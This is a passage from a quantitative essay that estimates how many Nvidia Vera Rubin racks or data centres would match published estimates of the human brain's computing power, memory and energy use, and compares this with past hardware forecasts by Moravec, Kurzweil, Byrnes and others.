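A fifth of a Vera Rubin rack is enough for Carlsmith's whole range, even at 40% utilisation. With ordinary racks, the same range requires anywhere from a quarter of a rack to a large building full of racks.

Using Nvidia's headline speed of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s per rack reduces the counts by a factor of nearly three. The result is less than a thousandth of a rack for a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, about 0.3 racks for 10^18, 280 for 10^21 and 2.8 million for 10^25. But the headline speed includes operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros, and it is measured in FP4, which is probably too coarse for synaptic weights.

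Even the FP8 counts are too low for the two most detailed models, which need precision closer to FP32. At the rack's FP32 peak, reaching 10^22 FLOP/s takes 1.1 million Vera Rubin racks, and reaching 10^25 takes 1.1 billion.

Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or about 382 racks. The site's peak FP8 performance would be 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly half the 10^21 FLOP/s estimate for the human brain.

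### When memory sets the count

A fraction of a rack couldn't run a brain-like model, even if it matched the brain's raw computing power, because the synapses wouldn't fit in its memory. Storing 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 5 to 48 Vera Rubin racks at one byte per synapse, and 120 to 1,200 racks at the 25 bytes per synapse that real simulators use.

Nvidia now lists the rack's memory bandwidth as 1,400 terabytes per second, 12% less than the 1,600 used in the earlier memory counts. Reading one byte from every synapse each millisecond therefore takes 71 to 710 racks instead of 63 to 630. Reading only the active synapses can still take less than one rack.

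The next table compares these counts with those for arithmetic on Vera Rubin at 40% utilisation. The models in the first three rows are assumed to read only active synapses, and the others to read every synapse each millisecond.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Racks for arithmetic | Racks for storage | Racks for reading | What sets the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/50,000 | 5–1,200 | Under 1 | Storage |
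| 10^15 | 1/500 | 5–1,200 | Under 1 | Storage |
| 10^17 | 0.2 | 5–1,200 | Under 1 | Storage |
| 10^18 | 2 | 5–1,200 | 71–710 | Storage or reading |
| 10^21 | 2,000 | 5–1,200 or more | 71–710 or more | Probably arithmetic |
| 10^22 | 20,000 | 5–1,200 or more | 71–710 or more | Probably arithmetic |
| 10^25 | 20 million | 5–1,200 or more | 71–710 or more | Probably arithmetic |

The storage column has the same figure in every row because storage depends on the number of synapses and the bytes stored for each, not on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The last three rows are marked "or more" because a detailed model keeps extra variables for each synapse and piece of dendrite. The 20,000 racks needed for 10^22 FLOP/s have enough memory for about 400 bytes per synapse if the brain has 10^15 synapses, or 4,000 bytes if it has 10^14. A model that stored more than this would need more racks for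 memory than for computation.

So a brain-like model with simple neurons would need between five and about 1,200 racks today, and estimates of the brain's FLOP/s hardly affect that number.

A program that only has to match the brain's performance might need far less memory. One Nvidia performance comparison uses an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include a network's weights. At one byte each, they would take up about half of one Vera Rubin rack's fast memory. If a program of that size could match the brain's performance while using 10^17 FLOP/s or less, one rack would be enough.

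### The largest data centre

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single H100, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Colossus 2 therefore has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at FP16 and 3 × 10^21 at FP8, the same as 8,200 GB200 racks or 2,400 Vera Rubin racks.

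At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 1.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. That would match about 1.2 million brains if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, 12,000 at 10^17, and one at 10^21. It would be an eighth of the speed needed for one brain at 10^22 FLOP/s, and less than an eight-thousandth at 10^25.

The site's memory would hold far fewer brain-like models than one would expect from the first of these figures. If its GPUs have as much memory as those in the GB200 and GB300 racks, the site has between 110 and 170 petabytes. That is enough for 1,100 to 1,700 models with 10^14 synapses at one byte each, but only four to seven with 10^15 synapses at 25 bytes each.

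Epoch AI has published different figures for Colossus 2. The August profile gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for the computing equipment, while an undated overview gives 1.475 million and 1,246 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Epoch AI updated in November, still gives 946 megawatts. It ranks Colossus 2 second, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Computing and power differ by the same factor of 1.3, so the larger figures probably include a stage of building that the smaller ones leave out. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so this gap isn't surprising. It is also small compared with the gaps between the brain estimates, which differ by factors of ten or more.

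No single program is likely to get all of this computing power. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the site. Large AI data centres typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, or 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at FP8. Growth from today's 1.5 million to that level would mean a doubling time of nearly 11 months, somewhat slower than the trend.

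Pilz and colleagues extend the trends from 2019 to 2025 and project that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at FP16, using two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power. They expect power to be the main obstacle. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI lists a 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi in 2030 at 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second, but describes this as a very rough estimate based on the site's power and completion year. One site could therefore pass 10^22 operations per second within a few years, though only at low precision.

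Building more data centres won't get us to 10^25 FLOP/s any time soon. At 40% utilisation, that would take 20 million Vera Rubin racks, which would draw about 4.6 terawatts. Dean projects that total US generating capacity will be 1.35 terawatts in 2027, less than a third of that.

### How long until one rack is enough

Suppose the speed of a rack grows by the same factor each year. After t years, the number of racks needed is today's number divided by that factor to the power t. It reaches one when the growth factor to the power t equals today's number. Peak speed is rack power times efficiency, so the growth factor is the product of the yearly factors for each. Taking logarithms gives:

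**years to one rack = ln(racks now) / ln(yearly efficiency factor × yearly rack-power factor)**

For example, matching the 10^21 estimate takes 280 racks at Nvidia's headline speed. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year and rack power stays the same, one rack would be enough in about 17 years (ln 280 / ln 1.4 = 5.63 / 0.336).

The next table gives the number of years for the same brain estimate, starting from three of today's counts.

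| Growth per year | From 280 racks (FP4 headline) | From 790 racks (FP8 peak) | From 2,000 racks (FP8 at 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 1.24-fold | 26 | 31 | 35 |
| Efficiency 1.34-fold | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| Efficiency 1.4-fold | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Efficiency 1.65-fold | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Efficiency 1.4-fold, and rack power doubles every two years | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The middle two efficiency rates come from Pilz and colleagues and from Epoch AI. The slowest follows from Dean's forecast that the power needed per H100-equivalent, including the building's overhead, will fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027.

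AMD's plans give the fastest rate. The company aims to make its racks 20 times as energy-efficient for AI in 2030 as in 2024, which works out to 1.65-fold a year. *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AMD estimates it has achieved a fourfold gain, ahead of the threefold it had planned for this stage and more than twice the historical trend. The measure is AMD's own, and because it covers AI training and inference, it may include gains from lower precision that a brain model couldn't use.

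The longer waits in the table assume that efficiency can keep growing that long. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency at FP8 can reach about 155 times that of a Rubin GPU before conventional chips hit their limit. That would reduce 790 racks to about five, so without more power per rack, the count might never fall to one. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of five in either direction, the count would stop between one and 26 racks.

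Even short-term projections can be wrong. In April 2025, Dean expected the Rubin GPU to reach 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP16, six times the speed of an H100. Nvidia lists 4 × 10^15, so his forecast was 50% too high. At FP8, Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as an H100, so a forecast of the same sixfold gain would have been too low.

For the lower estimates, one rack is already enough if memory isn't the constraint. A 40-kilowatt rack of H100s peaks at 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s at FP8, short of 10^17, while a GB200 rack has more than three times what is needed. A Vera Rubin rack exceeds 10^18 at its peak, and at 40% utilisation it would take another two years of 40% annual growth in efficiency to get there. Starting from Vera Rubin's FP8 peak, a single rack would reach 10^22 in 27 years if only efficiency grows, or in 13 if rack power also doubles every two years. Reaching 10^25 would take 47 or 23 years,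 respectively. Most of these longer waits extend beyond Ho and colleagues' limit.

### How fast rack power has grown

The shortest waits depend on fitting more power into each rack. Whether it is reasonable to expect that power to double every two years depends on which racks you look at.

In ordinary data centres, average power per rack grew slowly until recently. Upsite gives AFCOM's averages as 7 kilowatts in 2021, 8.5 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 27 in 2026. The average grew by 31% a year over the five years, but by 69% in the last year. Donnellan and colleagues found that, excluding the few sites with very dense racks, the average rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 kilowatts in the past year. They expect most new racks of current servers to end up at about 10 kilowatts.

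The power drawn by AI racks has grown faster. Nvidia's racks went from 40 kilowatts in 2022 to as much as 230 in 2026, which is growth of about 55% a year, while doubling every two years would be 41%. Over the same four years, FP8 speed per rack rose 20-fold, from 6.3 × 10^16 to 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Greater power accounts for a factor of almost 6 and better efficiency for 3.5, so more than half of the fall in the number of racks, measured in orders of magnitude, came from using more power per rack.

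That part of the fall in rack numbers saved no energy. The 790 Vera Rubin racks needed for 10^21 FLOP/s draw 230 kilowatts each, or about 180 megawatts in total. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year and rack power stays the same, one rack will be enough in 20 years. If rack power also doubles every two years, one rack will be enough in ten years, but it will draw 6.8 megawatts, as much as 30 of today's racks.

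A rack like that would need about 110 litres of cooling water per second if the water warmed by 15 degrees. Spheron describes 250 kilowatts as the industry's new ceiling for liquid-cooled racks. If rack power doubled every two years from 230 kilowatts, it would take less than three years to pass the 600 kilowatts that Nvidia first planned for Kyber. That pace is doubtful because Kyber has reportedly been delayed and its power may be halved. An increase from 230 kilowatts in 2026 to 300 in 2028 would be growth of only 14% a year.

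New racks also take time to reach most data centres. About a third of the operators surveyed by Uptime Institute typically replace their servers within three years, while 18% wait six years or more.

### A brain's compute in 20 watts

Matching the brain on its own power budget of 20 watts is harder. Dividing an estimate of the brain's computing power by 20 watts gives the efficiency a machine would need. The last column below shows how long reaching that efficiency would take if efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, starting from Vera Rubin's peak FP8 performance per watt at 230 kilowatts.

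| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per watt needed | Multiple of Vera Rubin's FP8 peak | Multiple of its headline FP4 figure | Years from the FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Already passed |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 910 | 320 | 20 |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 9,100 | 3,200 | 27 |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 9 million | 3 million | 48 |

At 40% utilisation, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 460 watts of a Vera Rubin rack's power today, or 23 times what the brain uses. Reaching the brain's 20 watts at that utilisation would take a little over nine years instead of seven.

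The 20-year figure for 10^17 FLOP/s is probably wrong, because conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit first. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate for FP8, a conventional chip using 20 watts for arithmetic could perform at most 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Their uncertainty of a factor of five either way puts the limit between about 5 × 10^15 and 10^17. Ordinary chip progress could therefore match the brain on 20 watts in the 2030s if the brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, but no conventional chip is likely to do so if it is equivalent to 10^18.

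A brain-like model also needs energy to fetch its weights. At the 40 picojoules per byte that Ho and colleagues give for reading main memory, fetching one byte for each of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second takes between 400 watts and 40 kilowatts. That is 20 to 2,000 times the brain's power consumption, not counting the energy for arithmetic. To run on 20 watts, the machine would have to keep its weights next to its arithmetic units, as neuromorphic chips do, or use far less energy to read memory.

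### Which inputs matter most

The central case assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a Vera Rubin rack runs at FP8 with 40% utilisation, which means 1/500 of a rack is enough. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The lowest utilisation is for a program that does one operation per byte it reads, and the highest is the 76% that Google researchers reported for processing prompts.

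| Input | Range | Racks | Width in orders of magnitude | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 1/50,000 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 53% |
| Utilisation | 76% to 0.11% | 1/960 to 0.7 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Number format | FP4 to FP32, both dense | 1/1,000 to 0.27 | 2.4 | 20% |
| Rack power | 190 to 230 kW | No change | 0 | 0% |

The shares are based on the assumptions that the inputs are independent and that every value in an input's range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Each input's contribution to the variance (a standard measure of spread) is then proportional to the square of its range's width on that scale. Rack power contributes nothing because the counts use Nvidia's published speed for the whole rack.

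The shares are rough, and the errors aren't quite independent. A detailed neuron model gives a high estimate for the brain and also needs high precision, so those two errors tend to add up. The table understates the brain's share, because Carlsmith allows for requirements well above 10^17. Extending the range to 10^21 doubles its width to eight orders of magnitude and raises the brain's share to 82%.

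Engineers could also determine the other two inputs fairly quickly once the program is written, since they would know its number format and could easily measure its utilisation. No comparable measurement would settle the estimate of the brain's computing power.

Projected dates are less sensitive to the assumptions than rack counts are, because they depend on logarithms. Each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by 6.8 years if efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, or by 3.4 years if rack power also doubles every two years. Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 therefore spans 27 years if only efficiency improves. Switching between Epoch AI's growth rate and that of Pilz and colleagues moves the 790-rack projection by only three years.

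When storage determines the number of racks, the estimate ranges from 5 to 1,200 because the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the bytes stored per synapse by a factor of 25. A simulator that needed only one byte per synapse would narrow the range to between 5 and 48 racks, even if we learned nothing more about how the brain computes.

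## Past forecasts and what matching the brain's compute predicts about AI

One rack now has enough raw computing power to match the brain on any estimate up to 10^17 FLOP/s. Since the 1970s, people have forecast when computers would reach this level, usually because they expected human-level AI to follow soon afterwards. Enough of their dates have passed to judge how accurate the hardware forecasts were.

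### The forecasts and their record

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his forecast changed. In the 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second by comparing switching in the brain and in circuits. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still allowed for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

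By 1988, when he published *Mind Children*, Moravec's estimate was 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both dates were cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. At the prices in AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), $1,000 could buy up to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that year.

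*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations per second and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. A gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, on sale since 2022, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and more at low precision. Such a PC costs well over $1,000, but the forecast was close. Moravec didn't expect intelligence to arrive with the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human ones by 2050.

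Kurzweil was too optimistic about personal computers. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16, by 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in late 2011, but no $1,000 computer is near it. Ho and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so 10^16 FLOP/s from H100s costs about $150,000, even at FP8.

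Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware to emulate a brain. For their spiking network model, which needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the price trend for supercomputers put the date at 2019 and the trend for ordinary computers put it at 2042. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) lists their other dates as 2033 or 2068 for 10^22 FLOP/s and 2044 or 2087 for 10^25 FLOP/s. At the H100's 2023 price, 10^18 FLOP/s cost $15 million, so the 2019 date was too early. In 2017, AI Impacts found that prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. At these rates, the cost would fall from $15 million to $1 million between 2028 and 2042.

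In 2015, 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $100,000 an hour, and Grace projected that the price would fall to $100 by 2027. An H100 used for five years costs about 75 cents an hour including electricity, so the 500 needed for 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $380 an hour. Her date may be a few years early, even with the added speed of FP8, which chips didn't offer in 2015.

Hardware is further behind on communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the price of matching the brain's TEPS at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. AI Impacts assumed the price would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2028. Scaling NVIDIA's record H100 run to the brain's TEPS range gives about $270 to $9,600 an hour for chips and electricity alone.

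| Forecast | Brain estimate | Target | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 PC | 2030 | Met by about 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 PC | 2020s | Close |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 PC | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Supercomputer | 2010 | Met in 2011 |
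| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | PC | 2020 | Missed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | First date missed |
| Grace, 2015 | 10^18 | $100 an hour | 2027 | Probably late |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | $100 an hour | 2022–2028 | Behind |

In 2017, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain at the cost of a human worker already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. A machine that replaces a $100-an-hour worker for three years is worth about $2.6 million. If the brain performs 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, matching it at that price requires 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. An H100 provides about 7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at FP8, which is within that range.

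Other forecasts use energy as the target, such as Anthony Boyles's article *When Will Computed Humans be More Energy-Efficient than Biological Humans?* The answer depends on whether the comparison is with the brain, which uses 20 watts, or the whole body, which uses about 100 watts. At its FP8 peak, a Vera Rubin rack needs about 180 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within a factor of two of the body's power use.

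The forum post *Thoughts On Computronium* gives a much later date, the year 300,000. It extends a straight line through Green500 records, which rose by about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt each year from 2014 to 2020. That line reaches 44 × 10^9 in 2026, but the actual record is 73 × 10^9. The post also assumes that the brain does about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Even with that figure, efficiency growth of 40% a year from Vera Rubin's FP8 peak would match a 20-watt brain in the early 2040s, if conventional chips can get that close to their limit.

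### The argument that hardware sets the pace

Moravec's interest in hardware came from his experience as a student. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec found that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple real-time vision. AI researchers' machines stayed at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for decades. When they became faster in the 1990s, robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances. Moravec concluded that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

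In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines wouldn't necessarily help with those. He added that if speed were the only limit, a funder could hasten AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

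Moravec replied that intuition needs both fast hardware and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and he accepted that a sudden, large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks. In his simple model, the price of computing halves every year, and a thousand researchers with ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest brings this forward to year 19, and keeping only ten, to year 14. But he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time.

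Hanson answered that the model needed an estimate of how many trials it takes to develop AI, and of how far computing can replace people. If each added researcher were as productive as the last, the best plan would be to stop work until the hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers at once. In 1994 he had already argued in *If Uploads Come First* that computers might match the brain's computing power well before anyone knew how to program them to do what it does.

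Kurzweil answered the software objection by arguing that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome behind it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He expected scientists to have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely by studying the brain. A short genome limits how much design information there is to find but doesn't show how long finding it will take. Biologists still can't properly simulate a worm with 302 neurons, and today's leading AI systems came from training networks on data, with little copying of the brain.

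If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the fastest supercomputer has had that much since 2008, but human-level AI didn't appear that year. Grace observed that passing human-level hardware uneventfully would be evidence against hardware being overwhelmingly important. Moravec's emphasis on cheap machines has held up better, because neural networks advanced quickly once ordinary researchers could train them on graphics cards.

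Software has improved quickly too. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) quotes an exchange that cites an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold gain from better algorithms over seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, nearly as fast as the long-term fall in hardware prices.

### The computation needed to train a brain

Carlsmith made his estimate for a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, published in draft in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take to train a system with human abilities, because a computer fast enough to run such a system is of little use until someone has developed the program.

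Her simplest comparison is with the computation a person's brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds of life, or about 32 years, comes to 10^24 FLOP. She also estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had done about 10^41 FLOP. She gave the lifetime figure only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Most of the rest went to figures between the two, based on how much data neural networks need as they grow.

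Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 of these lifetimes. GPT-4 took about 21 lifetimes, and GPT-3, released in 2020, took about a third of one. A single Vera Rubin rack running at FP8 and 40% utilisation would do one lifetime's computation in 23 days and Grok 4's training computation in 31 years.

Grok 4's total exceeds the lifetime figure for every brain estimate in Carlsmith's range. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it is five times the lifetime figure. So if the range is right, a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough with current training methods to produce everything a person can do. It might be enough with better methods, because people learn from far less text than these models do.

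Brains and AI also differ in how much computation training takes relative to use. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training takes several hundred million times the computation of a year's work. One explanation is that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors didn't live that long. Byrnes suspects this is only part of the answer and that the brain's learning algorithms are also different.

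### A current language model compared with the brain

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 49 billion active parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, plus some extra for keeping track of a long text. This is half the low end of Carlsmith's range and 1/200 of 10^15 FLOP/s. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people talk, so at talking speed the model would need less than 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

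Models of this size can write working software and answer difficult questions in most academic subjects, so 10^15 FLOP/s looks like an overestimate of what a computer needs for that kind of work. But the model doesn't control a body and learns little from experience once in use. Byrnes guesses that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in language models. A tenth of 10^15 FLOP/s is 20 times what the model uses, while a tenth of 10^13 is a fifth of what it uses. The result therefore fits some brain estimates better than others but doesn't rule any out.

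Byrnes made a similar comparison with GPT-3. He assumed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. In that time, a tenth of a cortex running at 10^14 FLOP/s would do 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a comparable step in GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. A commenter replied that the GPT-3 figure should be about 8 × 10^11 and the brain's might be as low as 3 × 10^11, which would make them roughly equal.

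The same commenter argued that training explains much of the difference in size. Developers have plenty of text but limited memory on each chip, so they train a fairly small model for a long time. The brain can form synapses easily but has little experience to learn from, so a large network that learns from little data makes sense. If that is right, a model can need little computation to run partly because its developers used hundreds of lifetimes of computation to train it.

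A model can also use more compute per second on a hard problem than in one conversation, because many copies can work in parallel. A hundred copies need 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is back within Carlsmith's range.

Current models' failures are poor evidence for a high estimate of the brain's computing power. If a model doesn't get better at a job over several months, it may need more computation, or its designers may not have given it a good way to learn. Byrnes favours the second explanation. He thinks the important human advantage is in working out how to do something unfamiliar, and that new ideas will matter more for this than scale. Success would be stronger evidence, because a system that could do everything a person does on 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s would show that this much computing power is enough.

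### One gaming PC or a hundred

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run at human speed an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it efficient.

He lowers Carlsmith's upper estimate of spikes through synapses to 10^14 per second, because he thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are better guesses. He allows one FLOP per spike. He would then cut the result by perhaps another factor of 100, because running the brain's learning algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. Similarly, a perfectly faithful Super Nintendo emulator struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, while emulators good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz machines. He therefore regards 10^14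 FLOP/s, about the speed of an RTX 4090, as a very conservative upper limit.

Memory is the weaker part of his case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. After readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That much data wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but he kept his 75% figure.

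Byrnes's critics think he has counted the wrong thing. One agreed that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second but said a GPU would need about 10^17, because its matrix units also process connections that don't exist. If the program instead fetched one byte for each operation, it would need the memory bandwidth of 100 such GPUs. The critic added that storing a network's knowledge in less memory usually means more computation each time the network is used. Byrnes doubts that the brain makes this trade, since GPT-3 is far more compact and, by his reckoning, doesn't need more computation per thought.

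Another commenter multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. Allowing for poor utilisation, he thought this would take 32 to 48 H100s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI with human abilities would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that the forecasters either expected no major improvement in algorithms or had in mind a less demanding kind of AI that a huge model could achieve by brute force.

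Much of this dispute is about whether the program has to copy the brain's circuits. If it does, storing a model of the brain with even simple neurons would take between 5 and 1,200 Vera Rubin racks. Byrnes lists this as one way he could be wrong, but he thinks it more likely that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to make up for it with scale.

### Electricity and wages

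Byrnes and others think that matching the brain's 20 watts hardly matters, because electricity is cheap compared with wages. The strength of this argument depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The table uses Ho and colleagues' costs for an H100, spread over five years, and assumes FP8 precision and 40% utilisation.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Electricity per hour | Chips per hour |
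|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| 10^15 | $0.09 | $0.90 |
| 10^17 | $9 | $86 |
| 10^18 | $86 | $860 |
| 10^21 | $86,000 | $860,000 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the machine is far cheaper than any worker. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it costs about as much as AI Impacts' $100-an-hour worker, and chips account for nine-tenths of that cost. So up to the top of Carlsmith's range, lower chip prices would reduce the cost more than lower power use would.

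Much of the efficiency gap between brains and computers comes from hardware, such as the distance between memory and arithmetic units. The brain may also use principles that engineers haven't found, which could mean that AI is far off, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. A transistor that used a tenth of the energy would narrow the gap without helping anyone work out how to program an AI. One reader of Cannell's essay *Brain efficiency* also noted that von Neumann was vastly more productive than most people on about the same amount of energy.

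Arguments from energy also go out of date quickly. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg estimated that a computer operation used around 25 billionths of a joule on average. At that rate, 10^15 operations per second would take 25 megawatts, while a Vera Rubin rack at 40% utilisation needs about 460 watts for the same work. Sandberg's figure was an average over the world's computers, so the comparison exaggerates the progress, but it shows how much energy estimates depend on the machine chosen. If matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, though, the electricity would cost $86,000 an hour even on H100s, and energy would be a serious obstacle.
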